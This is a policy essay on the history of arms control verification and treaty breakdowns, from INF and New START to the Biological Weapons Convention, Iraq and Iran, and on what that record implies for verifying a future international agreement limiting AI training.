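Inspectors could have verified disarmament. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament closely after 1918, and both the British and the French thought the supervision worked. But Britain did not want inspectors at home, because its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low and the Admiralty relied on other countries not knowing. If France had seen what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", it might have stopped trusting Britain's guarantee to defend it against Germany.

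The Cold War superpowers also worried from the start that inspections would expose their secrets. A 1951 CIA report noted that freer inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964. The SALT I talks succeeded a few years later without inspections, and Coe and Vaynman attribute that success to better spy satellites.

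### Where AI training falls

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the same change differently. In the early 1960s, American satellites could already find Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for spacecraft and nuclear weapons. By the early 1970s, its nuclear missiles were in underground silos and its space rockets had become larger and visibly different. American analysts could then tell them apart, so the United States stopped asking for inspections.

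Vaynman and Volpe sort weapons technologies by two features. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. When it is low, states need more information to detect cheating. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors are likely to learn about many things besides the banned weapon. The study covers 24 technologies but counts 29 cases, because some of the technologies changed over time.

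| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Limits worked with several kinds of monitoring. | Warships, combat aircraft, tanks. States relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production. States accepted intrusive inspections. | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology, satellites since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

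The one agreement in the bottom right-hand group, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspection system.

Washington and Moscow tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. They failed each time, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The Reagan administration thought inspections might in principle distinguish weapons from repair craft but would reveal too much about other American systems. Yet during the last round of those talks, the two governments agreed on intrusive inspections of missiles, so a general lack of trust can't explain why one negotiation succeeded and the other failed.

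Rivals can accept inspectors even when civilian and military activities look alike, as they did with nuclear power. In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by assuring it that West Germany was not building a bomb. The inspectors would learn little about the West German armed forces, because nuclear plants were separate from them.

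AI training is less promising. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by how a technology looks, how it is developed, how states deploy it and how quickly it can be converted from one use to another. A large data centre is easy to see, but developers make civilian and military models with the same chips and methods, and can quickly switch a site from one to the other.

AI is also becoming highly integrated. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector measuring a training run might also learn how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and how a leading company organises its research. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand group the "dead zone" and conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable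 challenges".

That conclusion fits military AI better than it fits a general prohibition. If states banned all training above a certain scale, inspectors would need to know only how large a run was, not whether it was civilian or military. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made mechanised armies easy to detect but deprived everyone of cars and lorries. A broad AI ban would likewise be easier to verify than a ban on military models, but it would forgo whatever good the larger civilian models would have done.

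The National Institute for Public Policy objects to comparing AI with weapons. It argues that inspectors can't count and cap AI like missiles because AI is a general-purpose capability and the real competition is over chips, factories and talent. But nuclear inspectors also track an input, bomb material, more than they track bombs. Their method could apply to chips, except that far more of the economy depends on chips than on enriched uranium.

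Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate what others do with AI than what AI they possess, since harmful actions are easier to observe. States could then respond only after the damage had occurred, which may be tolerable for a cyberattack but would defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence.

### Three inspections or seven

Even when two governments agree that they need inspectors, they may disagree about how much doubt the inspectors should remove. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven.

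Daley points out that neither number came from an instrument. An example with invented figures shows why no instrument could have supplied one. In this example, the Soviet Union has 70 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors choose among them at random.

| Secret tests in a year | Chance of inspecting at least one with three visits | With seven visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 42% |

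Seven visits would clearly be better but would still usually miss a single test. Inspectors would improve the odds by going first to the most suspicious sites. Scientists could estimate by how much, but could not say whether a 20% or a 42% chance of exposing a series of tests was good enough. That depended on how much harm the tests could do, how badly exposure would hurt Moscow, and what the US Senate would accept. The Soviet government also saw each extra visit as another chance for inspectors to spy.

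Critics could always find another reason to doubt that a test ban could be verified. For example, a state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How useful this is for cheating depends on the rock, the quality of the construction and the other traces that digging leaves. Opponents of a ban assumed that a cheat would manage all of this well, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. The two sides in the talks disagreed about more than the number of inspection visits, and they failed to agree on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later in 1963 left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

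### INF and START

Twenty-four years later, the same two states accepted inspections far more intrusive than the three visits Khrushchev had offered. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

Satellites alone could not verify this ban, because the missiles were small and their launchers could move at night. The treaty combined several methods:

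- **Data exchanges.** Each side declared how many banned missiles and launchers it had and where they were, and updated the list regularly.
- **Notifications.** Each side gave advance notice before it moved or destroyed them.
- **On-site inspections.** Inspectors checked the original lists and watched the missiles being destroyed. They could also make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five and 10 a year for another five. That allowed each side as many as 185 visits.
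- **Permanent monitoring.** Up to 30 American inspectors at a time watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.
- **A commission.** Officials from both sides met in a Special Verification Commission to settle disputes and technical questions.

These methods support one another. A data exchange by itself provides only each state's claims about its own forces. But once a state has declared where its missiles are, an inspector who finds one anywhere else has found either a violation or a missing notification, and does not have to search the whole country to establish that.

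The first START treaty, signed in 1991, applied the same methods to long-range weapons. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, so inspectors had to count weapons rather than confirm that there were none. One undeclared missile may be enough to prove a breach of a total ban, but checking a cap requires a reliable count. However, a small violation of a high cap does little harm, which is why Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of 100 nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero.

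New START, which took effect in February 2011, lowered the cap on deployed warheads to 1,550. It also allowed 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. On a typical visit, inspectors picked a missile and the hosts opened its nose section. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without learning their design. By early 2023, the US State Department had recorded 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications, and the treaty's commission had met 19 times.

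Random checks of this kind are much better at finding large violations than small ones. If a state put too many warheads on 5% of its missiles, ten checks would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If it did so on 20% of them, the chance would be 89%. A state that needed hundreds of extra warheads to gain an advantage would therefore probably get caught.

The need for inspection also shaped what the treaties limited. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), past agreements concentrated on dismantling missiles and bombers rather than warheads, partly because direct checks of a warhead could reveal its design. New START did not count warheads in storage. The two governments got a reliable count by leaving out much of what worried them, and deploying those stored warheads is now the quickest way for either side to expand its forces.

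### How New START ended

INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. Ending them limited what inspectors could learn, but each side then had to rely on its own intelligence. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied the accusation. The treaty's commission did not resolve the dispute, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

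New START lasted until 2026. Its inspections continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but the United States and Russia suspended them in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2021 the two countries extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed. In August 2022, during its full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States then stopped sharing most of its own data.

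Russia suspended the treaty without formally withdrawing and promised to respect its main limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) interprets the suspension as an attempt to gain leverage over Ukraine rather than a rejection of arms control. Without inspectors, US intelligence still had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but it was less sure about small violations. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the US compliance report for 2024, which found that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" for part of the year.

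In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Trump wanted a better treaty and that his officials wanted it to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's build-up. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did.

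Only a conditional promise remains, and neither side can check it on the ground. In July, a Russian envoy quoted in *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026) said that Washington was not yet talking about an outright increase in warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to bring stored ones back into use quickly. Russia has a similar option. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could add hundreds of warheads to missiles it has already deployed.

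On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and did not mention treaty negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reported.

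China has less reason than the United States and Russia to accept limits on nuclear weapons. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 for each of the other two. Beijing has long said that they must make deep cuts first. Xi's statement before the summit did not repeat this condition, as Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out, but he did not drop it either. If China saw itself as the weaker side in AI, it could object to equal limits on AI for the same reason.

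### Do the problems feed one another?

Daley argues that AI could turn these familiar difficulties into a loop:

1. A state fears that inspectors will learn its secrets, so it restricts their access.
2. With less access, the other side is less sure that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

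Better technology does not necessarily help inspection, because inspectors who can use AI to spot a forbidden training run can also use it to learn other things from the same data. For example, regular reports on chip use might reveal when a company runs its experiments, especially if analysts combine them with satellite images and electricity records. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI could extract from data its rival has stored. It might therefore allow less access as its rival's analysts improve.

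The first round of INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, looks much like Daley's loop. The United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused because it thought their real purpose was to study its other weapons.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the loop reversed. Soviet leaders decided that their military was using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so inspections would cause embarrassment but little danger. American officials realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. They asked instead for permanent access to only one production plant, and devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. They signed knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

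Demands for access did not keep growing afterwards. The first START treaty allowed 28 inspections a year and New START allowed 18, although by then Russia also had fewer sites to inspect. So fear of spying doesn't have to lead to ever greater demands. Negotiators can avoid this by finding a check that reveals less or by accepting more doubt.

Daley's main proposal is close to what the INF negotiators did. He wants monitoring that separates proof of compliance from all other information, and that lets the inspected state confirm what the inspectors have collected and kept. He calls this filterability. The sensor at the Soviet plant and the covers on New START's warheads are simple physical examples. No one yet knows whether anyone can do the same for AI chips against a determined government.

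Doubt about compliance would be harder to live with under an AI agreement than it was under the INF Treaty. Around 1990, each superpower had more than 10,000 long-range nuclear warheads, so a few dozen hidden INF missiles would not have left the other defenceless. In terms of the trust dilemma, being betrayed was only slightly worse than an open arms race, so neither side needed much confidence in the other. A hidden AI project might leave a rival defenceless if the first superintelligence proved decisive. Daley expects states to accept monitoring mainly if neither thinks that a short lead in AI would become permanent.

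An AI limit would also become outdated faster than a missile ban. A banned missile remained recognisable for as long as the treaty lasted, but if developers learn to train the same model with half the computation, a limit on computation would allow systems it once excluded. Officials would have to keep renegotiating the limit and the monitoring, and opponents could demand more proof each time. Daley suggests that the two sides test possible monitoring methods together before they take negotiating positions, as scientists did for nuclear tests, though that work took two decades.

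### What a few cases can support

INF and the START treaties show that hostile states can accept intrusive inspection. They are weaker evidence that trust was unnecessary. The Soviet Union's view of the West was changing in 1987, and its willingness to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States may have persuaded American officials that it was sincere. New START is a harder test, since its inspections continued through six years of sanctions and hostility after 2014. The dispute over the war in Ukraine ended them, although Russia still seems to have stayed close to the treaty's limits.

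The cases are less useful for explaining why agreements succeed. Between the two rounds of INF talks, the Soviet Union got a new leader, American negotiators redesigned the inspections, and both sides changed their minds about the risk of spying. Any of these might have been enough, or the treaty might have needed all of them. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for SALT I, while Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the rockets, even though Jane Vaynman co-wrote both papers. We can't tell which explanation is right from one failure followed by one success.

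Vaynman and Volpe studied every weapons technology that met their criteria, which reduces the risk of choosing convenient examples. But they judged for themselves how distinguishable and integrated each one was. They expect arms control to fail in only five of the 29 cases, and none of those five led to an agreement with adequate verification. Even if arms control had a 30% chance of success in each such case, it would still fail in all five about 17% of the time.

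AI may not belong in Vaynman and Volpe's sample. They left out "enabling" technologies, such as electricity and engines, which improve weapons without being weapons themselves, and they put AI in the same category. States have never agreed to limit these technologies, but they caution that this is poor evidence about verification, because states had little to gain from limiting electricity. Governments that feared losing control of AI would have much more to gain from limiting it.

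States also tend to sign treaties that require little beyond what they were already willing to do. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in the first New START data exchange, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers, both already below the limits it had seven years to meet. The United States had to remove 250 warheads from deployment but could keep them in storage. An AI prohibition would require both governments to stop work on which their companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and neither would have an equivalent of stored warheads to fall back on.

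## The arms control record: how agreements broke down

After New START's inspections stopped, American satellites could still watch Russia's missile silos. The states that banned biological weapons in the 1970s could not rely on satellites to check compliance, because a laboratory growing anthrax for a bomb looks much like one making vaccines from above. The Soviet Union, one of the ban's main sponsors, cheated on a huge scale. Other agreements failed because a disarmed state could not prove that it had disarmed, because a guarantor broke its promise, or because a new government withdrew.

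### The germ weapons ban and the Sverdlovsk leak

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, making or storing germ weapons. It has no routine inspections. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention also permits defensive research, which uses many of the same germs and much of the same equipment as weapons work.

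Soviet leaders signed the convention and then expanded their weapons programme. They hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian research organisation, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). One factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001).

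In April 1979, maintenance workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter in a vent. Anthrax spores drifted over part of the city, and at least 68 people died. That October, a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident. American analysts went back and reviewed satellite images and message intercepts from the spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound, and of a visit by the Soviet defence minister. They correctly concluded that anthrax had escaped from a weapons facility.

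It took more than a decade to settle the matter, for several reasons:

- Moscow blamed infected meat. This was plausible, because anthrax occurred naturally in the region and vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people.
- The city was closed to foreigners, and the Soviet government refused to let investigators in.
- Much of the American evidence was second-hand. The CIA showed it to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, who was sceptical. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual.
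- Proof of a leak would not have proved a violation, because a small amount of anthrax could have come from permitted defensive research.

An unsupported accusation also made the true one about Sverdlovsk harder to believe. The Reagan administration claimed that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were using a poison called "yellow rain", but investigators including Meselson found that the evidence did not support the claim. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence from Sverdlovsk supported the Soviet account.

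That October, the head of a Biopreparat institute defected to Britain and described the programme. British and American experts visited some of its sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious than before. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth and let Meselson's team into the city only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The team reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site. Experts still disagreed about what the plant had been doing. Meselson put the leak at a gram or less, while US intelligence analysts thought it was pounds.

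Yeltsin had been the regional party chief in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him. Hoffman published a memo from May 1990 in which a senior official gave Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading history of the programme. So a leader can give a false assurance while believing it. The same could happen under an AI agreement if an army or a company hid a project from its own government.

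The convention survived the cheating. The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because its nuclear weapons already deterred attack. It therefore lost little when the other side cheated, and had no need to resume making germ weapons itself.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections, so Soviet officials also could not use it to check their suspicions about the United States. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was running a secret biological weapons programme of its own until he toured American sites in December 1991.

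### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

The evidence against the Soviet Union was too weak to prove a suspicion that was correct. Before the 2003 war, nobody could disprove the main suspicion about Iraq, even though it was wrong. The UN had made sanctions relief conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. In 1991 Saddam Hussein ordered his officials to secretly destroy what remained and hide the evidence.

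*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), uses captured Iraqi recordings and later CIA reviews to explain why. Iraq had already given inspectors false declarations. Its leaders expected that admitting more would give the United States a reason to attack and would embarrass friendly governments at the UN. They decided to declare only what outsiders already knew and to make the declaration true by destroying whatever contradicted it. They also destroyed records that could have shown what had happened to the weapons.

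Inspectors could establish from other evidence roughly what Iraq had made or bought, but they then had to determine what had happened to it. In November 1995, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told Saddam that inspectors had proof of 200 biological bombs and that Iraq had to prove it had destroyed them. Without records or witnesses they believed, outsiders could not tell a bomb that Iraq had secretly destroyed from one it was still hiding.

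By then, admitting the truth had also become risky for Iraq. Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995 and began talking to inspectors. Iraqi officials packed hidden documents into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and tipped off the inspectors. The episode persuaded Western governments that Iraq lied skilfully and confessed only when caught, though the CIA later judged it a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the resulting trap, in which both further admissions and continued denial made it unlikely that the UN would lift sanctions.

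Iraq also had less and less reason to cooperate. In March 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made removing Saddam official US policy. Saddam told his advisers that he could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Pauly calls the general problem the assurance dilemma. A threat works only if the target believes that complying will prevent the punishment, and Pauly argues that the more believable a threat is, the harder it is to believe the promise not to carry it out.

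Saddam readmitted inspectors in late 2002, when he had no weapons programme left to give up. The United States invaded four months later. In a 2006 review obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), the CIA blamed analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

Scholars still disagree about how much weapons mattered in the decision to invade Iraq. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared weapons and terrorism and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve American dominance. If the second group is right, better records would not have prevented the invasion. Two political scientists writing on the blog Duck of Minerva offer a third view, that the invasion could have happened without anyone being irrational. A government that cannot tell whether its enemy is arming may choose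 to attack if it expects the war to do it little damage and the weapons to be important.

South Africa shows that a state can disarm secretly and later convince others that it has done so. It dismantled its six nuclear weapons before announcing in 1993 that they had existed. Inspectors could check its account because it had kept the operating records of its uranium plant. It was also ending apartheid, and no powerful state was looking for a reason to attack it.

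A state that had run a forbidden AI project before joining an agreement would be tempted to delete the model in secret, as Iraq did with banned weapons, but it would then have no evidence of the deletion. Even deleting a model in front of inspectors would not prove that no copy existed, so records of who had trained and handled it would matter more than the deletion. An amnesty for projects declared at the start would give states less reason to hide them.

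### Promises to states that gave something up

Saddam doubted that disarming would make him any safer. Three other governments gave up weapons or froze their development in exchange for promises of safety, or at least the prospect of better relations.

**Ukraine.** When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it or coerce it economically. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. For other disputes, the memorandum required only consultations. American negotiators had insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have implied a duty to fight.

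Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Vladimir Putin argued in 2014 that if Ukraine had had a revolution, it was a new state to which Russia had promised nothing. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money, which the Budapest Memorandum did not require.

In December 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry called the Budapest Memorandum "a monument to short-sightedness in strategic security decision-making" and said that only NATO membership would be a real guarantee. Bill Clinton, who signed it for the United States, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about persuading Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether Ukraine could have kept them. It would have had to take control of the warheads and learn to maintain them while facing Western sanctions and possibly a Russian attack. The clearer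 lesson is that the memorandum did not commit anyone to a response that would have made an invasion less attractive.

In December 2003, Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors. The United States and Britain lifted sanctions and restored normal relations. They had signalled to him that they no longer sought to overthrow him, but did not promise to protect him from a revolt. When one began in 2011, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO bombed Gaddafi's forces, and rebels killed him in October.

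North Korea's foreign ministry said that Washington had talked Libya into disarming and then attacked it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, publicly drew the same lesson. In May 2018, Donald Trump suggested that North Korea's leader could meet an end like Muammar Gaddafi's if he refused a deal. But North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, before the attack on Libya, so Libya's fate gave it an argument for keeping them but was not its original motive for building them. It is also unclear whether keeping his weapons program would have saved Gaddafi, because Libya was still far from having a bomb.

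**North Korea.** In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium reactor and the plant that extracted plutonium from its fuel, with inspectors watching. The United States promised to arrange for two new power reactors by a target date of 2003, to supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready, and to move towards normal relations.

The freeze held for eight years, but most other parts of the deal fell behind schedule. Two weeks after the signing, Republicans who disliked it won control of Congress. Oil deliveries were often late, and builders did not pour the foundations for the first promised reactor until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea had secretly begun to acquire technology for enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. American officials confronted it about this in October 2002. Washington and its partners stopped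 the oil deliveries, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted the reactor it had frozen. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later wrote that the intelligence on North Korea's uranium enrichment was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the framework. North Korea had breached the agreement, but the American response ended a working freeze on plutonium to punish a uranium programme that was years from producing a bomb. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, argued in *Hinge Points* (2023) that this was a serious mistake. Other American officials concluded that North Korea repeatedly seeks new rewards for the same concession. Defence Secretary Robert Gates said in 2009, "I'm tired of buying the same horse twice." North Korea said in 2003 that Iraq's experience showed that disarming through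 inspections invites war.

Governments tend to draw lessons that support what they already want to do, so these statements are better evidence of how they will argue than of why they acted. The cases also apply to some parties to an AI agreement more than others. Neither Washington nor Beijing would rely on the other for protection in the way Ukraine relied on other states. A smaller country might be in Ukraine's position if it gave up its own data centres in return for a share of AI's benefits and a promise that nobody would use AI against it.

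### The Iran agreement and the American exit

Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement with six major powers included measurable limits, inspections and time to respond to a violation, all of which the Budapest Memorandum lacked. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and dismantled about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. This increased the time Iran would have needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, other governments lifted most nuclear sanctions.

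In May 2018, President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal and restored sanctions. He objected that some of the deal's limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles and regional militias. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carried out the inspections, had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) calls the deal effective and verifiable, and describes the U.S. exit as a warning against leaving such a deal without an alternative.

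Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits one by one. Joe Biden's administration tried to revive the agreement in 2021 and 2022. Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under the next president, and the American negotiators replied that no president could give one. By June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA still uses that estimate, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

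On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on June 13, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined the bombing nine days later. Inspectors have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

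The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, while American and Iranian officials were negotiating. On June 17, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum that ended the fighting and allowed 60 days to reach a nuclear deal. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes a text under which the United States would end all its sanctions, but AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that American officials presented this as waiving sanctions without permanently ending them.

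The two sides disagreed about inspections within a week. Trump said that Iran had accepted them "long into the future", while Tehran said it had decided nothing (Sim, *Trump touts Iran inspection deal as Tehran disputes terms*, 2026). Fighting soon resumed. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) describes a pattern in which Iran hit commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the United States carried out limited strikes, and Iran then attacked American allies in the Gulf. In early July, the United States struck on two consecutive nights, and Trump declared the ceasefire over, three weeks after signing the memorandum. Each government accused the other of breaking it first, according to Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026).

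The 60 days ran out in August without a nuclear deal. *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister said he saw no need to meet the Americans for now, and that Trump later said, on November 12, that the United States did not need a deal. Inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025. In the latest quarter, they inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

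Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says this blames the victim, and Iran rejects unlimited inspections while it faces military threats, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). PressTV is a state broadcaster, and Iran may have other reasons to keep inspectors out. But Iraq obstructed inspectors for fear of giving an enemy a list of targets, and that fear is more reasonable in Iran, which two enemies have just bombed.

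The bombing badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but it also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium. Other governments could count on about a year's warning under the 2015 agreement, and now they have to guess how much they would get.

### What an exit does to later promises

Governments still negotiated with Washington after the American exit. North Korea's leader met Trump a month later, and Iran itself signed the 2026 memorandum. The political scientist Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge an opponent's threats by its current power and interests, and pay little attention to whether it kept its word in the past. Manara Magazine (2026), by contrast, argues that the pressure campaign after the exit did lasting damage to America's reputation. Iran's 2021 request for a guarantee suggests that the exit mattered at least to Iran, which had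 suffered from it.

The damage from a rival's withdrawal depends on how an agreement spreads concessions and benefits over time. In a hypothetical agreement meant to last ten years, one state receives a benefit worth 1 each year in exchange for concessions worth 4 in total. Its rival may get a new government after two years and another after six, with the same chance of leaving each time. The table uses invented figures to compare making all the concessions at the start with making them gradually.

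| Chance of exit each time | Expected length in years | Net gain, concessions at the start | Net gain, concessions spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 25% | 7.25 | 3.25 | 4.35 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 70% | 3.56 | −0.44 | 2.14 |

A state that expects its rival to leave an agreement will ask for benefits early and delay concessions that it cannot take back. This conflicts with the need to show that it is committed, because the most convincing concessions are often the hardest to reverse.

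An open exit is less dangerous than secret cheating because the other side knows it can resume its own work. Iran did this after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, and the most Iran could lose was the time and equipment it had given up. Under an AI agreement, notice of an exit would help the weaker state only if it still had time to catch up.

A formal treaty would make an American promise somewhat firmer than a political commitment like the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, which Obama never sent to the Senate. But Senate approval did not stop George W. Bush from leaving the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, or Trump from leaving the INF Treaty. China's leaders do not face elections that could bring an opponent of the agreement to power. That makes sudden reversals less likely, but it also means fewer people could object publicly if the leadership decided to cheat.

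### Accidents and misreadings

The 2026 attacks on shipping were deliberate, whoever ordered them. Several Cold War incidents more closely resemble the accidents that worry designers of an AI agreement.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. By the spring of 1960, they broadly agreed on a treaty banning all but the smallest underground tests, though not on how many inspections it would allow. On May 1, two weeks before Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were due to meet in Paris, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane near Sverdlovsk. The US government claimed that a weather plane had gone off course, but Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive. Eisenhower took responsibility for the flight but refused to apologise, and the summit collapsed.

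The flight was intentional, but losing the plane at that moment was an accident. Historians disagree about whether the summit would otherwise have produced a test ban. Some see a lost opportunity, while others doubt that the two sides could have agreed on inspections or settled their quarrel over Berlin. The pause in testing lasted another 16 months after the incident, until the Soviet Union resumed tests during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Inspections were still the obstacle when talks on a complete ban failed in 1963.

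In their 1972 arms agreements, the two governments removed the cause of this kind of dispute by promising not to interfere with each other's monitoring by satellite and other remote methods. An AI agreement could likewise specify which kinds of monitoring each side must tolerate, so that discovering a permitted sensor would not cause a crisis.

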